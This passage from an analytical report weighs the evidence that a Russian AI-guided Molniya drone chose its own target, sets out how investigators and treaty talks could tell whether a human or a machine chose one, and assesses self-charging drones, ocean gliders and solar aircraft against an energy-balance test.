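The target code is therefore the most important evidence. The Jetson Orin's memory was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Propane tanks were among them, according to dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia*. A drone that flies to a fixed point does not need a list of objects to attack. The day after the strike, Beskrestnov said these Molniyas usually ran YOLOv5, a freely available object detector,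 so the software seems to have been quite ordinary.

The code shows what the drone could attack. Establishing what it had selected when it crashed would take a log or a saved picture of the object it had locked on to, and the published accounts describe neither. The conclusion that it had selected the propane tank is an inference from its training and destination. The drone may have hit the wall before choosing anything.

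Outsiders have also checked only part of the evidence. Some of the Molniyas failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two. The reporters photographed a computer in each, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The link between that drone and the recovered software depends on what Ukrainian officials said.

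Ukraine is at war with Russia and benefits from publicity about a Russian "killer robot", so this limitation deserves some weight. The evidence is still far stronger than in the Libyan case. Ukrainian accounts of the AI Molniya began within days of the strike, well before the newspaper's investigation. Journalists saw hardware, and the manufacturer identified it. Beskrestnov says Russia fitted at least some of the drones with a separate circuit that detonates them when someone opens the top cover, which suggests it didn't want anyone to study them.

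#### What the drone chose

A person had already made the most important choice, whether and where to strike, by sending the drone to a gas station in a city. The drone chose only which of the tanks, pumps or other objects there to hit. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told The New York Times that "Machines are making decisions to strike", but in this attack that applies only to the drone's choice of object.

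This makes the attack hard to classify under the Pentagon's directive. If the gas station was the target, an operator had selected it and the drone only decided where on it to strike. The propane tanks at one chosen station also seem more like a particular formation of battle tanks, which the directive treats as a group, than like propane tanks in general. An American lawyer could therefore argue that the Molniya was a semi-autonomous weapon.

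It can also be argued that the drone chose its own target, because the operator probably never selected a particular tank and may not have known how many there were. The software compared the camera picture with a target profile and acted on a match, which fits the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon. Whether the drone meets the American definition depends on details that Ukraine has not published, such as where the software could search. The operator had chosen nearly everything if the software could search only inside the station's fence, but only a district and a type of object if the drone could have attacked any propane tank it passed in the last few kilometres.

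The deaths did not result from the choice of a target in either case. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The drone was attacking something else, and its software had apparently not identified those people as targets.

Autonomy may still have contributed to their deaths. A pilot with live video might have seen the building and climbed, or noticed people below and abandoned the attack. But an ordinary guided drone can also hit a wall, especially when the signal drops at low altitude. A successful strike on a propane tank could also have killed people at the station, since the label "propane tank" doesn't show who is standing beside it.

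Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on Ukraine's AI drones, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system. Her claim doesn't rule out that soldiers died in the Ukrainian attack Kokhanovskyy described, or that there were earlier deaths nobody documented. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that Russia inflicted "without a human in the loop", although a person picked the gas station.

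The Molniya's ability to choose an object at a place a person has selected barely earns the grade "combat-tested". Investigators recovered software for this from drones used in the attacks, but the grade depends on accepting the Ukrainian interpretation of the code. A broader ability to roam over a city and choose among its buildings is only claimed.

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Fedorov, who had by then left the defence ministry, said that in Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukrainian forces were themselves testing AI systems that select targets independently. Meduza, which relays his statement from The New York Times, adds that no deaths from the test attacks are known.

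Fedorov had recently run the ministry in charge of these forces, so he was in a position to know. His admission is also more believable than a manufacturer's boast because it fits poorly with Ukraine's public position. But the published account leaves out which drones were used, how many flights they made, what they attacked, how large an area they searched, and whether anyone could call them back.

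The tests seem to be recent or limited. In June 2026, while Fedorov was still minister, he called cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them "the next step", dev.ua's *Fedorov* reports. He expected Russia to eventually find a defence against Ukraine's current medium-range drones, and saw autonomy as the answer. His remarks imply that Ukraine was not yet routinely using drones that find their own targets.

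Crimea would suit this kind of experiment because it lies well behind the front line. Long distances and Russian jamming make a radio link hard to keep there, and a drone could search for radars or aircraft far from Ukrainian troops. Crimea also has a large civilian population, so the choice of search area and target profile would greatly affect the risk to civilians. The use of autonomous selection in Crimea is better supported than Kokhanovskyy's test because a former minister has described it, but no wreckage, recordings or results are available to confirm his account.

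### Ukraine's rule on the final decision

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* says that AI is used for navigation, recognition and locking on, but that "the final decision on target selection and engagement is made by a human operator". The ministry's description of an attack matches terminal guidance.

Press accounts describe a formal Ukrainian ban but differ on what it covers. Tom's Hardware writes that Ukraine forbids its drones to carry out the final stage of targeting autonomously when the targets are human. Dev.ua, relaying New Scientist's sources in the defence industry, also limits the ban to enemy personnel. Small Wars Journal describes a wider ban on using AI "during the final stage of target interception".

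Taken literally, the wider version of the ban can't be right, because it would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine's defence ministry tests and recommends. A ban limited to human targets fits the evidence better. It would allow a drone to choose a radar or an empty truck, and it could explain how the government permits tests in Crimea. Those tests would still conflict with the ministry's broader statement that a human operator makes the final selection, unless the ministry was describing normal practice, not experiments.

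None of these accounts quotes the rule or gives the date it took effect, so Kokhanovskyy's drones may have broken it, or the test may have come first. The discussions about relaxing the rule suggest that it has some force, since companies would be unlikely to ask for changes to a rule that everyone ignored. Still, the rule is a policy choice that officials can waive for a test and may soon loosen. It can change quickly, and the drones would need no new hardware if it did.

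### How rare are these attacks?

Drones that choose their own targets are a tiny share of the drones in the war. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, so Kokhanovskyy's ten would amount to about one in 200,000. Even ordinary AI guidance was uncommon then. In October 2024 Reuters reported that Ukraine had dozens of AI systems for its drones but used them on only a small part of its fleet (carried by The Christian Science Monitor as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*).

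Soldiers had more immediate solutions to jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian company commander said in 2025 that forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones, which a pilot still controls. AI guidance has since spread widely, but mostly as software that follows a pilot's choice of target. Ukraine's defence ministry wants every front-line drone to have computer vision. Frontliner's *AI soldier*, a Ukrainian survey of military AI, concludes that people still have the final say on strikes.

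Beskrestnov makes the best argument that target selection is spreading. He says Russia has put AI on Molniyas "on all fronts" and has expanded the technology much faster than Ukraine, which started earlier but put more effort into analysing reconnaissance video. This is worrying because Molniyas are cheap. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 of them a month, so converting even a tenth would give Russia thousands of self-guided attack drones every month.

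He warned that it would become a huge problem "if they use it on all Molniyas", which indicates that this has not happened yet. Euromaidan Press reported that same week that Ukrainian crews had just shot down an AI Molniya for the first time, over Zaporizhzhia. One confirmed interception against 30,000 Molniyas a month suggests that the AI version is a tiny share, but the comparison exaggerates how rare it is. Ukrainian units often find drones by their radio signals, and a Molniya without an antenna emits none, so more of them may get through uncounted.

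The totals are also uncertain. Euromaidan Press reports up to 10 ordinary Molniya launches a day towards Zaporizhzhia, whereas 30,000 interceptions a month would mean about 1,000 a day along the whole front. Both figures can be right only if Russia sends nearly all of its Molniyas elsewhere. Ukrainian investigators could give a better answer by publishing how many recovered Molniyas had no antenna, and how many of those contained code for choosing a target. So far they have described only a few of the recovered drones.

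## How can an outsider tell whether a person or a machine chose the target?

Someone who sees only the explosion usually can't tell who or what chose the target. Selection happens in software, and a drone that waits for a pilot's command can carry the same camera, computer and warhead as one that chooses its own target. The difference may be a single setting in a file, which a soldier can change a minute before launch, and the warhead usually destroys the computer that held the file.

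Even if a drone's computer survives, the most useful information may be gone. A program normally keeps its current list of detected objects in working memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. An investigator can read only what the software saved to permanent storage, and the designer of a disposable drone has little reason to make it record why it dived.

The choice may also have happened on a different machine from the one that attacked. In a network of sensors and weapons, one machine may spot a possible target, another may confirm it and a third may attack, and these roles can change with the circumstances, as Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. An investigator who recovers the attacking drone would then have only part of the system.

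### Four explanations for one strike

Suppose a drone hits a fuel tank at a depot a few kilometres behind the front. It may have flown to preset coordinates. A pilot may have marked the tank on a screen before the radio link failed, or steered the drone to the tank over a fibre-optic cable. Or the drone's software may have picked the tank. The table lists the traces an investigator would typically expect in each case.

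| Evidence | Preset coordinates | Target marked by a pilot before the link was lost | Control through a fibre-optic cable | Selection on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antennas | None needed for control; perhaps one for satellite navigation | One for control and video | None needed for control; a cable spool instead | None needed for control, but the drone may have one |
| Radio signals | None needed | Video signal until the link fails | None needed | None needed |
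| Processor | Simple autopilot, or a stronger computer if the drone navigates by camera | Computer that can track an image | Simple flight controller | Computer that can run an object detector |
| Stored images | Terrain images if it navigates by camera | Perhaps a picture of the marked object | None needed | Often terrain images; perhaps pictures of typical targets |
| Code | A destination, with no list of targets | A tracker; perhaps a detector that helps the pilot | Basic flight control | A detector, target labels and a rule for choosing a match |
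| Flight path | Straight to a fixed point, even if the target has moved | Search, then a dive that follows the marked object | Corrections possible until impact; range limited by the cable | Flight to an area, then a turn towards a match |
| Logs | Position compared with the destination | Pilot's lock command, then loss of signal | Pilot's commands until impact | A match above the threshold, then an attack with no pilot's command |

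The processor is among the least useful findings, though it tends to get the most publicity. A computer like the V2U's Jetson may serve only for navigation or terminal guidance, so its presence is consistent with three of the four explanations, and stored terrain images are consistent with at least two.

A missing control antenna is more informative because it rules out a pilot who marked the target by radio. The investigator then has to look for a control cable. Old cable covers much of the ground near the front in Ukraine, so a strand beside the crater proves little, but an empty spool in the wreckage is good evidence that the drone used one. Even a cable shows only that a person could steer the drone, because the software might still have chosen the target while the pilot watched.

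The target's movements can help too. If the drone hit a truck that had parked ten minutes before the strike, nobody could have entered the truck's coordinates an hour before it. A fuel tank stays where it is, so a hit on one is consistent with preset coordinates, a pilot's choice or a machine's choice. Radio recordings are also ambiguous. A video signal that stops shortly before impact suggests that a pilot marked the target and then lost the link, but some drones may start searching for targets only when the link fails.

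Findings that seem to support each other may add less than they appear to. In an invented example, one in ten drones of some type chooses its own targets. All of those have a powerful processor, and so do half of the others. Finding the processor raises the chance that a drone chose its own target from 10 percent to about 18 percent. Half of the drones that choose their own targets have neither a control antenna nor a cable, compared with one in twenty of the others. Finding that a drone has neither, by itself, raises the chance from 10 percent to about 53 percent.

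Combining the two findings would give 69 percent if they were independent, but they probably aren't. A drone with no link has to navigate by itself, so nearly all such drones may carry the processor. In that case the estimate stays near 53 percent, and an investigator who counted the processor as separate evidence would get too high a figure.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Wreckage is usually the best evidence, if someone independent can examine it. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has unusually good access to captured Russian drones and publishes lists of their parts, as it did for the V2U. But it works for one side in the war and decides which findings to release. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, photograph parts and use serial numbers to trace where they came from. This can show who made a chip and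 sometimes how it reached a drone factory, but not what software a programmer later loaded onto it.

Recovered drones are also an unrepresentative sample. A drone that works properly ends up in fragments, so intact computers come disproportionately from drones that crashed, failed to explode or were brought down by electronic jamming. Investigators will therefore find a new targeting mode more often than its share of flights would suggest if it fails frequently, and may hardly find it at all if it works well.

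Starting a captured computer can overwrite its logs, so an examiner should first make an exact copy of its memory and give that copy to a second laboratory. This would have strengthened the Zaporizhzhia case, in which reporters saw the hardware but Ukrainian experts interpreted the code.

Video from the drone is weaker evidence than it looks. A box around a truck may come from an object detector or from a pilot who has just locked on, and an editor can add one later. Footage from before the lock is the most useful, because the camera may pan from one vehicle to another as the pilot chooses, but short clips often leave this out. If the explosion destroyed the drone, the footage must have been sent by radio or cable, so at least one link worked until the last frame. Armies also tend to publish hits rather than misses, so a collection of clips can't show how often the software chooses wrongly.

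Makers' brochures can show what a weapon is supposed to do, but not which mode a soldier used. STM's changing description of its Kargu-2 shows how much the wording can depend on the audience. The operating instructions in a manual may be more useful than the slogans, especially if they explain how to turn off the requirement for operator approval.

Officials are often well informed but have a reason to shape what they say. An admission that embarrasses the speaker's own side, such as Fedorov's about Crimea, deserves more weight than an accusation against an enemy. But even an honest official can be wrong about a weapon's settings, as the Patriot officer was in Hawley's account of the 2003 Hornet shootdown.

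People on the ground can report whether a drone circled, trailed a cable or changed direction, but they can't see what made it turn. The soldiers who planned the flight are the most valuable witnesses because they know whether they entered a point or an area, and can say whether anyone was watching a screen. But they may fear punishment, or their captors if they are prisoners, which could affect what they say.

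An outsider can change one thing at a time only in a supervised trial. An observer could place two vehicles on a range, keep their positions secret from the team, cut every link to the drone and see which vehicle it attacks. Repeating the flight with the vehicles swapped would show whether the drone was reacting to the vehicle itself or flying to a set location.

Thirty successes in a row don't prove that a weapon is reliable. A drone that picked the wrong object one time in ten would still complete thirty trials without an error about 4 percent of the time. Trials also show only what a weapon can do, so they can't establish whether a person or the weapon chose the target in a particular strike.

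### Why the code is not enough

Investigators can learn a lot about a drone's capabilities from its recovered software. They can read the list of objects that the detector recognises, the confidence threshold and the conditions that start an attack. If the code lets the drone attack without an operator's command, the drone can in principle choose its own target. Investigators can also load the software onto an identical computer, play footage of the place where the drone struck and see which object the software selects.

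The list of labels alone may not show what a drone will attack. The drone might use a "person" label to pick targets or to hold fire, just as ZIR's software can use its label for civilian cars to avoid them. If governments adopted the ban on targeting people proposed in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), an inspector would have to check what the program does after it recognises someone.

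The code also allows for many possible actions, and a log records which ones the drone took. The following invented logs come from two copies of the same drone with the same settings. On both flights, the pilot could mark a target, and the software could take over if the pilot had not done so by the time the link failed.

| Seconds before impact | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Pilot marks object 12, a truck | Drone enters the search area |
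| 55 | Radio link fails | Radio link fails |
| 20 | Tracker is still following object 12 | Detector labels object 31 "truck", score 0.86 |
| 19 | Dive continues | Software starts an attack on object 31 |
| 0 | Impact | Impact |

Suppose a pilot chooses a truck as the target on drone flight A, and the software chooses it on flight B. The antennas, processor and code would be identical, and the radio recordings would probably look the same. Only the log would show whether the pilot or the software chose the truck. A good log would also save a few pictures, because the tracker on flight A might lose the pilot's truck behind a building and lock on to a different one. The drone would then hit a truck the pilot hadn't chosen, but its label in the log would still be object 12.

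In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status and identifying the actual person or object to attack. He argues that the duty continues until the last step is complete, so a commander can't fully meet it by switching the weapon on. On flight B, an officer may have gathered information about the area and decided that trucks there were lawful targets, but the software identified the individual truck 20 seconds before impact. A log would help a court see whether a person or the software did each step.

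### What governments have to disclose

Governments hold much of this information, but few rules oblige them to share it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its members to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, but not to publish the answer. The United States and Turkey have not joined the treaty, although the US Department of Defense has its own legal review policy.

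American rules add a second internal check. The Pentagon's directive covers weapons from design to use, including guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", according to an annotated edition by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The White House has ordered an update, but the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. It also calls for the technology to be auditable by "relevant personnel", which doesn't include journalists or foreign investigators. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to congressional committees each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it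 approves and deploys.

No international body inspects autonomous weapons. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit a plant and test samples for banned chemicals. But an army could remove a targeting program from its drones before an inspection and reinstall it soon afterward, so inspecting the drones would prove much less.

### What the Geneva talks agreed

The main talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible future instrument. EJIL: Talk! reports that the group characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable" of finding, choosing and fatally attacking a target without a human operator stepping in.

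According to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called this a working characterisation and stressed that it depends on what a system can do, rather than what its designers intended. Someone examining a Super aEgis II could therefore classify it without knowing whether any customer had ever switched off the password. Investigators could likewise classify a drone from its recovered code, without a log.

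It is unclear whether a drone is already "capable" of choosing its own targets if it needs only a small software change to do so. EJIL: Talk! raises a similar problem for networks. Read literally, the wording could cover a sensor just because its data may feed into an attack, so states might have to review equipment that nobody would call a weapon. Classifying the system would still not establish whether a person or the machine chose the target in a given strike.

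The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, relied on each state to investigate itself and had no clause on outside inspection. States were to ensure "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting possible violations. The draft also encouraged them to exchange practices on weapons reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowances for national security and trade secrets.

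States disagreed even over a paragraph about internal investigations. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Russia called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and asked the group to delete it. Pakistan replied that the paragraph left every state free to decide how its investigations would work. On 3 September the chair presented a shorter version with only the essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript.

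The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide the next step. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But any member could block a decision, so the majority gave up one phrase after another to try to win over Russia and the United States. At around two in the morning on the last day, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone because Russia had objected to them.

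The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the agreement as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

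The agreed wording gives outsiders no new way to check whether a person or a machine chose a target. Any verification measures would have to come from the drafting over the next two years, and Russia or the United States could veto them.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

The closest thing to a verification proposal in the Geneva talks is a requirement for traceability, which roughly means being able to reconstruct afterwards what a weapon did. The December 2025 draft lacked this requirement. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers noticed the gap at an online consultation in January. The summer draft required weapons to be traceable and explainable as well as predictable and reliable.

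Pakistan made the best case for keeping all four terms. A commander can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and nobody can investigate an attack afterwards or hold a person accountable for it without traceability and explainability. Russia had said earlier in the debate that it still didn't understand what the terms meant or how states would apply them, and had offered to help define them. The chair kept the terms on 3 September and added an explanation. When he described the adopted report a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he mentioned a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and effects, but he didn't name traceability.

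An attack log is useful evidence only if its owner can't secretly rewrite it later. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep secure records of each attack and use cryptography to make later changes detectable.

Such a scheme can use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash as the original. After each flight, an army could calculate the hash of the log and send it to an outside body, which would learn nothing about the flight from it. If a dispute arose later, the army would show inspectors the log, and they would recalculate the hash to check that nobody had altered the log. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes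 for a million flights would take up only 32 megabytes.

The scheme can prove that a log hasn't changed since the army sent the hash, but not that the log was true when the hash was sent. An army could record a command that no pilot gave, or never report an embarrassing flight. Inspectors could compare the log with wreckage and radio recordings, and gaps in a numbered series would show that flights were missing. Neither check would catch a drone that the army had never recorded.

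Attacks by drones without a link to an operator are harder to investigate, because the log is usually destroyed with the drone. A crash-proof recorder would add weight and cost to a weapon that may be built from plywood. A cheaper option is to record the mission file before launch, including the search area, time limit, target profile, software version and mode. This record would show whether anyone had allowed the drone to select a target, which is the main thing nobody has established about the Kargu-2 in Libya. It wouldn't identify the object that the drone selected.

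Secrecy is the objection governments are most likely to insist on. An enemy could learn from a log how a drone recognises tanks, and so how to build a better decoy. On 4 September Turkey said for the record that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Hashes partly address this objection, because an army would reveal a log only after a disputed strike and could restrict it to a few inspectors. But someone would still need the power to demand the log, and a government that rejects even a paragraph on its own internal investigations is unlikely to give foreigners that power.

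A perfect log could also make a poor decision look better than it was. It might show that an operator approved a target at 14:05:41, one second after the software proposed it and just after approving eleven others. An investigator would have good reason to doubt that the operator had chosen the target, even though the operator approved it.

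## Which machines find and use energy without human help?

Claims about energy are easier to check than claims about who chose a target, because an observer can measure how much energy a machine takes in and uses. Some ocean craft and Mars rovers have run for months or years on energy from their surroundings, and solar aircraft have done so for weeks. Small drones can also recharge themselves, but they spend most of their time recharging.

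### The energy-balance test

Over a full cycle of charging and working, a machine must take in at least as much energy as it uses:

energy in ≥ energy out

The cycle has to include the hardest part of the job. For a solar aircraft that means at least one night, and for a rover in a place with dark winters it means a year. The trial must also outlast the battery. A robot that starts with 1,000 watt-hours in its battery and uses 5 watts more than it collects will run for 200 hours, or just over eight days, so a week-long demonstration would look like a success. An observer can catch this by checking that the battery is as full at the end of each cycle as it was at the start.

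Many robots have to stop working in order to charge. Let *w* be the power such a robot uses at work and *c* the net power that reaches its battery at rest. The test then becomes:

*c* × resting time ≥ *w* × working time

If the robot rests no longer than necessary, the two sides are equal, and it rests for *w*/*c* minutes for every minute of work. The duty cycle *d*, its share of time at work, is therefore:

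*d* = *c* / (*w* + *c*)

A robot that uses ten times as much power as its charger supplies can work at most one-eleventh of the time. A bigger battery lengthens the working and resting periods but doesn't increase that share. If the extra weight makes the robot use more power, the share falls.

### A drone that hangs from a power line

The University of Southern Denmark has built a drone that charges from overhead power lines (Hoang, Nyboe and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Overhead Powerline Recharging for Uninterrupted Drone Operations*). It is a 4.3-kilogram quadcopter with a camera that shows which way the cables run and a radar that measures how far away they are. The drone approaches a cable from below, and two sloping guides steer the cable into a split magnetic ring, which closes under the cable's pressure. The drone can be more than 20 centimetres off course and still catch the cable.

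The alternating current in the cable creates a changing magnetic field. That field drives a current through a coil wound around the ring, and this current charges the drone's battery. Magnetism also keeps the ring shut, so the drone can switch off its motors and hang from the cable.

The battery holds about 155 watt-hours. Below 45 percent charge, the drone struggles to take off, so only 55 percent of the battery, or about 85 watt-hours, is usable. That is enough for 7.5 minutes in the air, which implies that the drone uses about 680 watts in flight. On a line carrying about 300 amperes, it charged at 50 watts. Replacing 85 watt-hours at that rate takes about 100 minutes, and the formula gives:

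*d* = 50 / (680 + 50) ≈ 7 percent

The result depends heavily on the current in the line:

| Line current | Charging power | Charging time | Share of time in flight | Flight per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 A | 15 W | 346 min | 2% | About 30 minutes |
| 300 A | 50 W | About 100 min | 7% | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 A | 181 W | 28 min | 21% | About 5 hours |

The researchers measured charging power between 100 and 300 amperes and calculated the value for 1,000 amperes by assuming that power keeps rising linearly with current. The flight shares follow from their figures.

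Fifty watts is comparable to the charging rate of some commercial drones. Tseng, Chau and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Recharging and Flight Mission Planning for Battery-operated Autonomous Drones*, list charging times of 90 and 180 minutes for two commercial quadcopters. Given the size of their batteries, that works out at about 51 and 43 watts from an ordinary charger. The Danish drone has a low duty cycle mainly because it needs so much power to stay in the air. Its charging equipment adds to the problem, because the magnetic ring and coil weigh 800 grams, almost a fifth of the total, and Tseng and colleagues found that a drone's power use rises almost in proportion to the weight it carries.

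### How long is "essentially unlimited"?

Hoang and colleagues describe the drone's endurance as "extended, essentially unlimited". Their longest test lasted just over two hours and included five cycles of flying and charging. To fit in five cycles, they used and recharged only about 20 percent of the battery in each. That is enough for less than three minutes of flight, so the drone probably flew for around 14 minutes in total. The researchers had not yet programmed a real inspection, so the drone hovered under the cable instead.

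A person started and stopped each charge by clicking a button on a laptop. The software can make both decisions from the battery's voltage, but the researchers could not test this properly because they weren't allowed to fly the drone while crewed aircraft were in the area. The researchers did not otherwise intervene. When one landing went outside the safety margins, the drone aborted the attempt and tried again by itself.

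The claim of "unlimited" operation rests on the battery's voltage recovering fully after each flight. The drone therefore passed the energy-balance test and could, on energy alone, keep repeating the cycle, but the test was much too short to reveal what else might stop it. At 50 watts, the drone would go through about 13 full cycles a day. If its battery lasted 500 cycles, someone would have to replace it after five or six weeks. The researchers also left bad weather for future work. Their results support the grade "demonstrated" for a few hours of self-charging, but unlimited operation is only claimed.

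The press made the claim sound even stronger. New Atlas wrote that the drone could stay aloft "pretty much indefinitely", and a reader objected in the comments that a drone sitting on a power line is not aloft.

The drone also depends on a live line. When the current is too weak to keep the ring closed, the drone uses its own battery to hold on, so a power cut would both stop the charging and drain the battery.

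### From the test line to the grid

The first tests took place on a low-voltage line at an airport in Odense. The University of Southern Denmark has also charged a drone from a working 150,000-volt line, which it describes as a world first. Charging power depends on the current, so a higher voltage does not in itself make charging faster. It does create stronger electrical interference, which could disrupt the drone's electronics.

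The Danish drone can recognise a nearby cable, but finding the right part of the grid is a separate problem. CINEA's *Drones4Safety* describes a related EU project in which cloud software used satellite navigation to guide a drone with a low battery to the nearest line. The drone didn't have to search for energy because people had already mapped the power lines.

The most advanced successor is a drone from Nomadic Drones, a start-up in Munich. Nexithon Technologies' *The drone that lives on the power line it monitors* (2026), an article on an investment company's website, reports that the four-kilogram drone lands on live lines of up to 420,000 volts. It charges in much the same way as the Danish one and measures the line's current, temperature, vibration and sag. Grid operators can use these readings to work out how much electricity the line can safely carry at that moment. EE Power's *Self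 Charging Drones Offer Utilities Continuous Line Maintenance* gives a charging time of about two hours, close to the Danish result.

Nomadic reports that its drones have spent more than 20,000 hours on live power lines in Germany, Norway and the United States. It has about 30 drones with roughly six grid operators, though its chief executive did not say whether all six were paying. That is an average of about four weeks per drone, most of it presumably spent parked, since a drone of this kind can fly for only a small part of the day.

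Nomadic's drone can measure the line while it charges, so it can be useful almost all the time even if it rarely flies. Some coverage did not clearly distinguish monitoring from flying. IT之家's *Nomadic 无人机停高压电线上就能充电，每架可负责监测 25 公里电网线路* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a drone that can fly almost continuously without returning to base. Tyson (2026), in *Energy companies deploy drones that can recharge by straddling power lines*, describes the company's offer more accurately, writing that the drone can monitor the grid "without ever returning home".

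Part of that is still only planned, because customers won't be able to move the drones remotely until 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies. Fixed sensors stand every one to five kilometres along a line. One drone is supposed to cover about 25 kilometres, but it can replace several sensors only if it can move between their locations. The figures for routine use all come from the company, so Nomadic's drones don't yet meet the standard for "deployed".

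Reducing the power a machine needs can also improve its energy balance. *Exploiting Light To Enhance The Endurance and Navigation of Lighter-Than-Air Micro-Drones* (2026) describes a small drone that floats with the help of a gas lighter than air and charges from solar cells. Keeping it stable takes almost a third of the energy that a standard drone uses, and it needs only about 1.5 watts while navigating. In one experiment, its battery charged steadily for an hour under light about as strong as direct sunshine. A drone like this would be hard to control in wind and can't carry much.

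### Ocean craft

The best-established self-powered robots work at sea, partly because a boat uses no energy to stay afloat. Weather agencies, scientists and navies use them regularly, so their grade is "deployed".

The Wave Glider, made by the American company Liquid Robotics, is a surface float joined by a cable to a set of underwater wings. When a wave lifts the float, it pulls the wings up through calmer water, and their angle turns some of that upward motion into forward thrust. As the float drops, the wings sink, tilt the other way and push forward again. The craft moves without converting wave energy into electricity. Solar panels on the float power its computer, radio and instruments.

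In November 2012 a Wave Glider called Papa Mau reached Australia, a little over a year after leaving San Francisco. It had covered about 9,000 nautical miles at an average of roughly one knot, with a stop in Hawaii. Waves propelled it, so it didn't have to search for energy, while people chose the route and monitored its progress. Barnacles and wear are usually a bigger threat to such a craft than a lack of waves, and it can't clean its own hull.

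Saildrones, made by another American company, use a rigid wing to sail on the wind and solar panels to run their electronics. In 2019 one sailed around Antarctica in 196 days, starting and finishing at the same New Zealand port. The company's largest model, the Surveyor, also carries a diesel engine. It can stay at sea for months, but people have to supply its fuel, so it doesn't have full energetic autonomy.

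Temperature differences can power a machine too. An underwater glider changes its buoyancy to sink or rise, and its wings turn some of that vertical movement into forward travel. Most gliders change their buoyancy with battery-powered pumps, but the Slocum Thermal glider uses wax that melts and expands in warm surface water, then freezes and shrinks in the cold water below. These changes in volume move fluid in and out of a bladder, which changes the glider's buoyancy. Over the winter of 2007–08, one of these gliders crossed the deep basin between two of the Virgin Islands more than 20 times. Only its propulsion was self-powered, because its electronics ran on ordinary batteries.

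A float called SOLO-TREC, built by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, came closer to full independence. It used the same melting and freezing to generate electricity for its pump, instruments and radio. Each dive yielded about 1.7 watt-hours, and the float dived three times a day, for a daily total of about 5 watt-hours. That would keep the Danish quadcopter in the air for less than half a minute. It was enough for SOLO-TREC because the float only moved up and down, drifted with the current and did very little most of the time.

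All these craft collect energy that comes to them, so none of them has to forage.

### Solar aircraft

A solar aircraft can't stop to recharge, so its panels must collect enough energy by day to keep it flying and to fill its batteries for the night. Suppose an aircraft needs 250 watts on average, or 6,000 watt-hours a day. With twelve hours of sunlight, its panels must supply an average of 500 watts during the day, and its batteries must hold at least 3,000 watt-hours for the night. If winter cuts the sunlight to eight hours, the panels must supply an average of 750 watts, even though the sun is weaker, and the batteries must hold at least 4,000 watt-hours.

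Designers make solar-powered aircraft very light and give them very large wings. Many of these aircraft also fly in the stratosphere, above the clouds and most of the weather. The best-known example is Zephyr, built by the Airbus subsidiary AALTO. Its batteries charge by day and power both the aircraft and its equipment at night, according to AALTO's *Solar-Powered Flight and Payload*.

| Aircraft | Longest flight | How it ended |
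|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes (2025) | Ditched in the Indian Ocean |
| Skydweller | 8 days and 14 minutes (2026) | Lost in the Gulf of Mexico after a storm |
| ApusNeo | More than 80 hours (2026) | Still in the air when New Atlas reported it |

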